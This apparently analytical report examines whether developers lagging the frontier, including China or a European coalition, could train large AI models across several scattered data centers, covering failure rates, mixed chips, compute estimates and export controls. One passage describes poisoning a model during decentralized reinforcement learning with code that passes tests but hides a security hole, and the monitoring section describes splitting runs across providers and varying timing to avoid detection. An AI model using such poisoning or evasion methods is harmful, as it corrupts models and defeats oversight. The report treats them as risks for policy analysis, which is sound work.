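Commercial developers have since spread this kind of training over several regions. *AuroraRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning over slow networks, says that production training at the coding company Cursor spanned three regions with AI chips and four with ordinary processors. It cites this as an example of a job that can need more computing power than one region supplies. Cursor used professionally run data centers, so its setup is closer to a follower's situation than INTELLECT-2's network of volunteers is.

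### How much of a developer's computing can be split up

At INTELLECT-3's ratio of training to generating machines, a follower whose largest site has 80,000 chips could train there on attempts generated by 220,000 chips elsewhere. How much this helps depends on how much of a model's development is reinforcement learning.

Even the final training run is a small part of total spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of training released models with that total at three companies.

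| Company | Period | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Different sites can run separate experiments, and generating synthetic data needs no communication between machines. However, some experiments and unreleased models require large training runs, which may need a big site. The shares are also uncertain, particularly MiniMax's, and they measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of the FLOP is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

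Companies behind the frontier may have less of this easily divided work than the leaders. Denain and Wu suggest that these followers can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many experiments. The final run would then take a larger share of their computing. If the leading labs slowed and a follower caught up, it would have to run more of its own experiments, which it could spread across its sites.

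Part of the final run can be spread out too, because it includes reinforcement learning. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. About 85% of the total compute went into Cursor's additional training, according to a company graphic described in Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*. That figure probably overstates the share of compute that is easy to spread out, because Cursor's method also includes further pretraining on code. A general-purpose model may also need a different mix of pretraining and reinforcement learning than a specialist coding model.

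### The base model still has to come from somewhere

Reinforcement learning builds on what a model learned in pretraining. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush explains that Cursor found that lowering the pretraining loss made later reinforcement learning more effective. Jaghouar and colleagues likewise thought that larger gains than INTELLECT-2's would probably require a better base model.

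A follower can avoid the cost of pretraining by starting from an open-weight model, as Prime Intellect and Cursor did. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5, built this way, ranked third on an index of coding agents from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One base model can also support several generations of improvement. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came only from later stages of training.

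But a follower that relies on open models depends on other developers to keep pretraining better ones and publishing their weights. Cursor, which had relied on open models, said in May 2026 that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI at the giant Colossus 2 site, using ten times as much total compute.

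## What happens when sites differ in chips, speed and reliability?

A follower that gathers chips wherever it can find them will rarely have identical sites. One may have Nvidia chips and another Huawei chips, one may be years older than the rest, and one may be available only at night. In ordinary data parallelism, all the other sites have to wait for the slowest one.

Suppose a developer has four equally fast sites and adds a fifth that is half as fast. If each gets a fifth of the batch, the fast sites spend half their time waiting, and the five together do only as much as two and a half fast ones, which is less than the original four did alone. If the fifth site instead gets half as much text as each of the others, all five finish together and do the work of four and a half fast ones. But the developer has to know each site's speed in advance, and a site that suddenly slows or stops still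 holds up the others.

### How often a large cluster fails

One failed chip or cable is usually enough to interrupt a synchronized run, so interruptions become more frequent in proportion to the number of chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives the rule:

time between cluster interruptions = time between interruptions per chip / number of chips.

The Google team assumed one interruption per chip per year. Meta had far fewer interruptions per chip when it trained Muse Wonder on its Prometheus cluster. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 47,000 chip-hours between interruptions, or 5.4 years per chip. Firmware fixes and other changes later raised the average to more than 54,000 chip-hours.

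| Chips in the run | At one interruption per chip per year | At one per 47,000 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Every 33 minutes | Every 2.9 hours |
| 100,000 | Every 5.3 minutes | Every 28 minutes |
| 1.2 million | Every 26 seconds | Every 2.4 minutes |

Prometheus was far less reliable at first. It began with about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 chips, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian trade-press report. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would have stopped every seven seconds. Over the following year, Meta cut the number by 99%, to about 11 a day for every 8,000 chips. That is one interruption per 17,000 chip-hours, so this count and the figure of 47,000 probably cover different periods or kinds of interruption.

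Hardware failures caused more than 70% of the interruptions when Meta pretrained Llama 3 (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026, *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*). Meta therefore keeps spare chips ready. ServerNews reports that each Prometheus rack has 72 chips, with 64 in use and eight ready to replace any that fail.

Lee and colleagues report that Muse Wonder's goodput, the share of cluster time spent on useful training steps, was more than 85% in pretraining and more than 90% in reinforcement learning. If pretraining used 100,000 chips, a 15% loss would mean about four minutes lost per interruption. If the 85% figure excludes spare chips, about 76% of the installed capacity was doing useful work.

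Prometheus counts as one site here, although its hundreds of thousands of chips fill several linked buildings in New Albany, Ohio. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network layer that joins data centers and regions at 16 to 48 petabits per second per pair of regions. That is at least 40 times the capacity Microsoft has given for its Fairwater network. Google reported goodput of 97% and 93% for Gemini runs that used several data centers. Companies may measure goodput differently, but there is no sign in these figures that using several sites lowers it.

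### Keeping a failure inside one group

Splitting a run into independent groups limits how much work a single failure interrupts. In Decoupled DiLoCo, groups train without waiting for one another, so the rest carry on while one recovers. To test this, the team simulated random schedules of failures for up to 2.4 million chips. Real training runs on roughly a thousand chips then followed these schedules, using smaller batches whenever simulated chips dropped out. The table shows the simulated goodput.

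| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group that cannot shrink | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| One group that can shrink | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Two groups | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| Eight groups | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Sixteen groups | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

A training run that cannot continue with fewer chips has to wait until the missing ones are back. If it can continue without them, the whole cluster still pauses for tens of seconds while software rearranges the work. With 1.2 million chips and an interruption every 26 seconds, the next failure often comes before the cluster has recovered from the last one. If the chips are split into eight groups, each group has 150,000 chips and fails every three and a half minutes. Each group's goodput is 88%, the same as for a single cluster of that size.

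The chart in Douillard's announcement compares the 88% for eight groups with the 27% for training that cannot shrink around failures, and omits the 58% for training that can. The 58% is the fairer baseline because Google's Gemini team had already described such software in 2025. Compared with that baseline, eight groups get 1.5 times as much useful work out of the same chips, while the chart implies 3.3 times.

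Even the smaller advantage depends on a pessimistic failure rate. At Meta's later rate of one interruption per 54,000 chip-hours, a million chips would be interrupted about every three minutes, close to the simulated case of 150,000 chips. In that case, eight groups raise goodput from 88% to 98%, which is worth about 11% more compute. That does not make up for the roughly 25% extra compute that eight replicas needed in Charles and colleagues' tests at 2.4 billion parameters. A developer with one reliable site would therefore have little reason to split its run just to contain failures. For a follower whose chips are already in several places, the higher goodput offsets part of the efficiency lost by training across sites, and it offsets more if the chips are old or badly maintained.

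The simulated failures hardly changed the finished models' benchmark scores, but they could make a run hard to debug because updates arrive in an unpredictable order. The team's software records that order, along with every failure and recovery, so engineers can replay a run and get exactly the same model.

### Groups that run at different speeds

The team also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's own chips, with four groups on each. The paper's text lists the chips as TPU v5e and v5p, but the caption above the results lists v6e and v5p, which is probably correct because Douillard also gives that pair. The slowest groups trailed the fastest by 18%, and the team added artificial speed differences of another 10%.

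| When the synchronizer merges updates | Goodput | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight groups report | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one group reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one group reports, plus a short grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Waiting for every group left the faster ones idle part of the time. Without any waiting, the synchronizer usually merged the work of just one group at a time, and the model became much worse, especially at vision. A grace window of up to one training step let the synchronizer include enough of the other groups' work to restore the quality without lowering goodput.

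The speeds in the test differed by only 18%, so it provides little evidence about sites where one is two or three times as fast as another. The model was also small and trained on only 26 billion tokens. A developer can narrow speed gaps by putting more chips in the slower group.

Some sites may be available only part of the time, for example when other customers are asleep. One experiment imitated this by running four groups continuously and adding up to 12 more for part of the run, so that half of the total arithmetic was done while the extra chips were available. If the extra groups double the speed during that half, the run should take 75% as long as it would without them (0.5 + 0.5/2). Decoupled DiLoCo took exactly 75%. Ordinary data parallelism took 102%, because it had to copy the model to the new chips each time and then exchange gradients over long links with no reserved bandwidth.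 With four times as many groups during that half, Decoupled DiLoCo took 62% and data parallelism took 80%. Benchmark scores stayed about the same throughout.

### Chips from different makers

Developers in China often have to combine chips from several companies. *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) says geopolitical tensions and shortages have made large clusters of identical chips harder to build. Chips from the same company can also differ. The Huawei cluster used to test *ETH* (2026), a system for training on mixed hardware, contained three versions of the Ascend 910B that differed in speed and memory.

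Chips from different makers cannot normally take part in the same all-reduce, because each maker has its own communication library, such as Nvidia's NCCL or AMD's RCCL, and these libraries do not work together. General-purpose libraries can connect the chips, but they copy all the data through the host computers' memory, which is slow. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that sends data directly from one chip's memory to another's over the network. For an all-reduce, chips from the same maker first combine their gradients using that maker's library, and the groups then exchange the results.

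The researchers tested HetCCL on chips from three unnamed makers and on the A800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. HetCCL transferred data 17 to 19 times as fast as Gloo, a general-purpose library. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia server and one server from another maker, and each step took only 7.6% longer than on two Nvidia servers.

Larger combinations were less efficient. Four mixed servers were 56% faster than two Nvidia servers and 64% faster than two of the other make, which is about 80% of the two pairs' combined speed. Going from four servers to eight increased speed by at most 51%, so the share fell to about 60%. The library also adds no failure handling to what the chipmakers' libraries provide, which would matter in a run with frequent interruptions.

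Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, connected eight Nvidia H200s to eight AMD MI325Xs. The mixed system reached 98% of Nvidia-only throughput with one model and 94% with another. These figures appear to be per chip, since the mixed system had twice as many chips as the baseline. The AMD chips alone reached 97% and 92%, so the two types of chip differed little in speed. Training often hung during development and needed extensive debugging to become stable.

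Mixing chips within a replica is much harder when they differ in memory as well as speed. Meng and colleagues divided the 32 layers of a 7-billion-parameter model between two kinds of chips, whose specifications match those of two Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 910B and Biren's BR104P. The faster kind had half as much memory. Dividing the layers by measured speed gave the faster chips 21 layers, which did not fit in their memory. Dividing them by memory gave the faster chips 8 layers, which did fit, but those chips sat idle 59% of the time and the system wasted about 65% of the combined speed of all the chips.

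MemX searches for better arrangements, such as having the chips with little memory discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed, while the others keep theirs. The researchers measured it on only 20 chips and simulated larger sets of 40 and 60. *H2* (2025) describes training on more than 1,000 chips from several makers, which is still far fewer than a frontier run needs.

A follower can avoid most of this work if each of its sites uses chips from a single maker. Each site then trains its own replica with its chipmaker's software, and only the occasional updates pass between different kinds of chips. The updates are lists of numbers that ordinary processors can combine, as they do in Decoupled DiLoCo's synchronizer. Google's mixed-chip run is the closest test of this approach, but Google made both kinds of chips and the software for them.

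### What several owners add

When the sites belong to different owners, the developer has to decide whose updates to trust. In a plain average of 20 updates, one participant can cancel the other 19 by sending an update 19 times as large in the opposite direction. Limiting the size of updates stops this attack. Quality checks like Covenant AI's catch updates that make the model worse, but an update can improve the average score and still introduce a hidden flaw.

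Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) presents ways to poison a model during decentralized reinforcement learning and explores defenses. A participant could submit a program that passes all the tests but contains a security hole. A checker that only runs the tests would approve it, and training would reinforce the flaw. A company or state that owns all the sites has no outside participants, but an insider or intruder could do the same thing. The owner also has to catch wrong results from faulty chips.

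Secrecy is another problem, because every DiLoCo site holds a full copy of the model. The remote machines that generate attempts for reinforcement learning also need the full weights. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive or takes 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. A thief can pick the site with the weakest security. If each of ten sites had an independent 2% chance of a successful break-in during the run, the chance of at least one would be 18%.

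When the sites have several owners, the participants can keep a copy of the model, so this kind of training suits models that the developer plans to release anyway. Splitting the model's layers between machines gives some protection. In the Pluralis-8B run, the outside machines never held all the layers. A single owner can set the same security rules at every site, but it has more buildings, staff and links to protect than on one campus.

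Each site also needs engineers to keep it running. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware update that stopped automatically six days into its rollout across a large fleet because too many machines were restarting badly. Those machines had hung before the update reached them. The engineers changed the automatic check to exclude them and finished the rollout nine days later. A developer that depends on several owners has to get each of them to install such fixes, and each new type of chip brings its own drivers and faults.

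A single company can limit how many chip types it uses and apply a fix at all its sites. A state that takes over sites from several companies would have one chain of command, but it would start with the companies' mix of chips and software.

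## How large a run could a follower assemble from scattered sites?

The size of a multi-site run is the product of five quantities:

effective compute = chips × speed × utilization × time × fraction kept.

The first four give the FLOP that the chips perform. Multiplying this by the fraction kept gives the FLOP that a single site would need to train an equally good model. For example, if training at several sites takes 1.37 times as much compute, the fraction kept is 1/1.37, or 73%.

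### Five sites of 100 megawatts

Suppose a developer has five 100-megawatt sites, each with about 70,000 H100-equivalents, and uses them all for 100 days at 35% utilization. At a peak 16-bit speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per H100-equivalent, over 8.64 million seconds, the sites perform

5 × 70,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

By Epoch AI's rule for additional replicas, five sites training with DiLoCo need about 1.37 times as much compute as one site to get the same result, so their run would be equivalent to 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at one site. The exact loss depends on how often the sites synchronize, so 7 to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a reasonable estimate.

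A developer with enough fiber could avoid most of this loss by using ordinary data parallelism. For a mixture-of-experts model as sparse as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, trained in batches of 100 million tokens, this would require a link of about 170 terabits per second (Tbps) at each site. Sending 4-bit updates every 100 steps instead would cut the requirement about 400-fold, to 0.4 Tbps, but the developer would lose about a quarter of its effective compute.

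The computing power that 100 megawatts can support varies widely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 90,000 per 100 megawatts. Colossus 2 has about 117,000 per 100 megawatts, but Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has only about 48,000, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts. Depending on the chips, five 100-megawatt sites could perform between 7 × 10²⁶ and 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP before losses.

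The amount of computation also depends on arithmetic precision. In its design for a 10-gigawatt run, Epoch AI assumed 30% of peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit. On that assumption, the five sites would do 1.7 times as much computation. The leading labs can also use 8-bit arithmetic.

### More sites or more time

The table applies Epoch AI's rule to different numbers of 70,000-chip sites. The rule probably overestimates the loss from using two sites, which was almost zero in Google's tests, and may underestimate the loss from using 20.

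| Sites | FLOP performed in 100 days | Effective FLOP in 100 days | Effective FLOP in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 4.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 6.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 20 | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 × 10²⁷ |

If the largest models of late 2026 used 1 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a 100-day run across five sites falls just short of that range, and a 180-day run reaches its lower end. A run across ten sites is within the range at either length.

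OpenAI's latest generation of models offers a rough check. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips and had 400,000 more coming. Each chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, so 100,000 of them could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilization, almost exactly what the five sites achieve after losses. All 500,000 could perform 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time. The length of OpenAI's run is not public, so GPT-6 Astra's actual training compute could be well above or below 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

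Doubling the length of a run doubles its compute, while doubling the number of sites adds only about 75%. But chips and algorithms keep improving during a long run, so a rival run that starts later can overtake it. Epoch AI thinks the trend toward longer runs could end around 2027 and suggests that developers might then spread training over more clusters.

### One company with several medium sites

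CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI chips, owns several sites of the right size. Epoch AI projected that by mid-2026 it would have 250,000 H100-equivalents in Denton, Texas, 160,000 at a site called Helios and 79,000 in Marble, North Carolina. Together the three sites could perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷ after the losses from using three replicas. But CoreWeave would first have to take the chips away from its customers, which include Microsoft at Helios.

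Google's sites around Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, show how medium-sized sites add up, although Google is not a follower. Epoch AI lists four of them, with 80,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents each and about 510,000 in total. In 100 days they could perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nearly all of that compute would contribute to training, because the short private links between the sites allow ordinary data parallelism.

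Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, with 130,000 H100-equivalents, could do 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. With two more sites of that size, the company could reach about 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after losses. A single Chinese company could therefore get close to the bottom of the frontier range if it could obtain about 400,000 H100-equivalents and dedicate them all to the run for three months.

### China

A government could go further by pooling the chips of several companies. China's total is uncertain, partly because many of its chips were smuggled in. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United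 States. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, so China's share would have been about 2 million.

With ten sites and the same assumptions as before, a quarter of ChinaTalk's total would yield an effective 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, half would yield 2.7 × 10²⁷, and all of it 5.4 × 10²⁷. In theory, China could therefore reach the bottom of the frontier range with about a fifth of its chips, but would need nearly all of them to match the top.

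Several things would reduce these figures. Ten sites holding half the total would average 140,000 H100-equivalents, more than Zhangbei has, so a real pool would probably include more and smaller sites. A government cannot count on chips in other countries. Many of the chips in China are Chinese designs, whose software Epoch AI describes as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for several years, although they can train on domestic ones at extra cost. If utilization were 25% instead of 35%, every figure would fall by more than a quarter.

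Some developers have tried large runs on domestic chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats whether this is technically plausible as an open question. Even if Meituan's claim is accurate, the run used one cluster, so it doesn't show that Chinese chips can train a model across several sites.

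The two sites with published estimates, Zhangbei and Horinger, are about 250 kilometers apart and together have 211,000 H100-equivalents. At 35% utilization, they would need 157 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger to add 23,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, which would cut the time to about 141 days.

China's supply of new chips is growing slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Even if smuggling gave Huawei ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI, because Nvidia will get much more computing out of each gigabyte.

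Imports could increase China's computing power much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so these chips would more than double ChinaTalk's total. In 100 days, they alone could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP before losses.

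### Europe

Europe has less computing power than China, and US companies use some of it. Epoch AI found that, as of May 2025, Germany and France played only marginal roles in large AI clusters, while China had 15% of the world's cluster performance. *Compute Forecast*, from the forecasting project Europe 2031, projects that the continent's AI data centers will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At 70,000 H100-equivalents per 100 megawatts, that is 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A quarter of that capacity would match the five-site example, so a European coalition could in theory train a model with 7 to 8 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP.

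The practical obstacle is getting control of the sites. At Sines in Portugal, for instance, Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the user of the 32,000 H100-equivalents installed so far. Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 gigawatts of capacity by 2031, 37% of it in France, and lists several planned sites of a gigawatt or more. If developers build them, one of them could hold a run that would need ten sites today, although frontier runs will probably be larger by then.

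### A volunteer or paid network

Networks of many small owners have far less computing power. In 2025, Epoch AI compared them with two older projects that gathered computing power from the public. One of them, Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Over 100 days, that is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or between a fiftieth and a 240th of the late-2026 frontier. Even this is generous, because it assumes that training would use the machines as fully as protein simulation did. At Covenant-72B's 24% utilization, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

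Bitcoin is a more favorable comparison because it pays its participants. Epoch AI valued the network's machines and infrastructure at about $30 billion, based on $30 million for each of the 943 exahashes it computes per second. Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models, but the same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin needed a valuable currency to attract that much investment, so a network that gives its models away would need another source of income.

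Epoch AI concluded from these comparisons that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, train models using 50 to 5,000 times the compute of the largest decentralized runs of 2025. It still thought they were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The slower growth of decentralized runs since then supports that view.

Such networks would need far more machines for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Finishing one in 100 days would take about 28,000 of the eight-chip machines that trained Covenant-72B, running at the same speed as they did then. Covenant-72B's training used an average of 17. Applying Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for 10,000 replicas would raise the requirement to about 165,000.

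Idle chips have become harder to find, though Epoch AI pointed out that the world has plenty of chips outside the biggest sites and that some may be idle for long periods. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI bought up capacity, so an owner with spare chips can usually find a paying customer. In October 2026, after 36 interviews, the Decentralization Research Center reported that it had found working alternatives to concentrated AI in most parts of the industry, but not in chip manufacturing or frontier-scale training.

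### Is the shortage one of chips or of large sites?

The lack of a large site is a handicap for a single training run. A Chinese developer limited to Zhangbei could use only about 5% of the chips in ChinaTalk's national total. Training across several sites removes most of this handicap. By Epoch AI's rule, ten sites lose about 36% of their effective compute, while the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. China's scattered sites are therefore a smaller problem than its lower total compute, provided the sites have good internal networks and their owners cooperate.

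The shortage of chips is clearer when a follower's research is counted along with its final training run. Final training runs accounted for 10% to 23% of spending on research computing at OpenAI and MiniMax. If the same share applies to a follower's computing, a developer planning a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 4 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP for research and training together. The five sites in the example would take between 14 months and two and a half years to do that much, even if they served no customers.

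Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the leading developers had for research, training and customers in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
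| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together, these five had about 6.1 million, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. Even SpaceXAI had almost twice as many as the five-site developer.

Money also limits how large a run a follower can assemble. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Joining scattered sites lets a follower use the chips it has for one large model, but it still needs money to buy more.

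### What pooling costs

A developer that devotes all its sites to one run has to stop serving customers and running other experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and customers in 2025. Under the same split, a developer with 350,000 H100-equivalents across five sites would have 175,000 for research.

The lost income would be large, but a government could afford it. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025, when it had roughly a million H100-equivalents on average, or about $1.75 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that price, renting out 350,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days would bring in about $1.5 billion, or $1.9 billion after the 30% rise in prices. A company might lose more if customers who switched to a rival never came back.

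Stopping experiments could be more damaging. Researchers use them to choose the model's design, data and training settings, so a developer that pauses them for 100 days will have less to build on when it starts the next model, especially if it can no longer copy the leaders. The developer could instead run experiments on the worst-connected sites and use the rest for the main run, but the model would then have to be smaller.

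To pool their computing power, rival companies would also have to agree on who supplies the chips, whose methods and data to use, and who may keep the finished model. Chinese companies that compete for customers would have little reason to make such an agreement voluntarily.

The Chinese government has some means of forcing an agreement. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the National Unified Computing Power Network, which China launched in 2022 to pool computing across the country, much as a grid pools electricity. Its goal was more than 300 exaflops by 2025, equal to about 300,000 H100s if the target refers to 16-bit arithmetic. CSIS also notes that one senior official, Ding Xuexiang, oversees both the central science commission and the group that approves mergers and directs funding for bottleneck technologies.

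Such a grid can send separate jobs to wherever machines are free, which is much easier than joining those machines for a single training run. But the grid still gives the state an inventory of chips, links between sites and some practice assigning work across companies. Europe would need agreement among national governments, private owners and, in many cases, the US companies that rent the chips.

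### If the leading labs slow down

Followers normally have to catch up with a frontier whose training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a follower's stock of chips grew at that rate, it would fall behind the frontier by another factor of two each year.

If the leading labs stopped training larger models, the target would stay fixed and become easier to reach, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. If the target is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the top of the late-2026 range, and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed threefold a year, an equivalent model would take about 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP after two years. The next table shows how long a developer would have to wait before it could match the target in a 100-day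 run with the chips it has now.

| Sites of 70,000 H100-equivalents | Compute needed falls threefold a year | Falls twofold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 5 | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |

With threefold progress, joining five sites instead of using one would let the developer reach this target a little over a year sooner. After three years, a single 100-megawatt site would be enough.

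Cheaper chips shorten the wait further. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has risen by about 30% a year. If the five-site developer's stock of computing power also grew at that rate, the developer would catch up in about 1.4 years instead of 1.7.

These waits could also be longer. The leading labs produce much of the algorithmic progress, and a slowdown that included research would leave followers with fewer ideas to copy. Some improvements may show up only in large-scale experiments. Followers would also have to rediscover methods that the leaders had kept secret.

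A slowdown could have a more immediate effect on the supply of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, but they own very little of the hardware they use. If they stopped large training runs but kept serving customers, they would need fewer chips, and the owners would look for other tenants. A follower with enough money might then rent a whole frontier-scale site and not need to connect scattered ones. This depends on whether the slowdown restricts only the labs or also the companies that own the chips.

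Matching the last frontier model is much easier than continuing at the old pace of growth. Another year of fivefold growth would take the top of the range from 5 × 10²⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training a model of that size across ten sites in 100 days, with the same losses, would require about 13 million H100-equivalents, more than four times ChinaTalk's estimate for China. A pooled Chinese effort could still improve capabilities through better algorithms and reinforcement learning, but it could not soon restore the growth in training compute that the US labs had sustained.

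### Export controls and monitoring

Governments can influence who is able to train large models mainly by restricting the supply of chips or by watching the places where many chips are in use. Multi-site training affects these two methods differently.

Export controls limit how many chips a country can get, and a follower needs at least as many chips for a multi-site run as for a single-site one. In their 2025 paper *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan therefore expect such controls to stay relevant. They also suggest paying attention to memory and to the networking equipment that connects chips inside a machine, which every site still needs.

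Some chips get past the export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If these chips arrived in small batches and ended up in many data centers, multi-site training makes them more useful, because a developer can use them together without moving them to one place. Chinese customers can also rent chips in other countries. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally allow this, subject to restrictions on who the customer is and how they use the chips. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot enforce its existing policies unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

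Proposals to monitor AI development often assume that a frontier run needs one huge, visible site, and Kryś and colleagues worry about what happens if this stops being true. One danger is compute structuring, in which a developer splits a run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job and none reports it. This is much easier for a run near a legal threshold than for one at the frontier. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a run of that size needs only about 3,300 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or about 330 from each of ten providers.

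Inspectors could look for clusters that regularly exchange data, but they would need information from several competing providers. A developer could also vary the timing of its exchanges to hide the pattern. Kryś and colleagues add that a peer-to-peer network would be hard to shut down if its model proved dangerous, because it would have no central operator. They acknowledge that no training network had yet become fully decentralized. They also see benefits in decentralized training, such as less concentration of power and access to private data that its owners would not hand over.

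Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing power, told Transformer that fears about monitoring are overstated. Even counting the chips at all their sites, only about a dozen companies own enough to train a frontier model, so a government could track chip purchases instead of buildings. Cloud companies already know which customers rent large numbers of chips, and the sites would be hard to hide. Ownership has since remained concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

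Heim and Pilz also argued that secret sites would need large amounts of new fiber, and that the construction would reveal the sites. This argument has weakened because, with low-communication training, the five-site run in the example needs only about 0.4 Tbps per site, half of one 800-gigabit channel on an existing fiber. A developer could lease that capacity without new construction.

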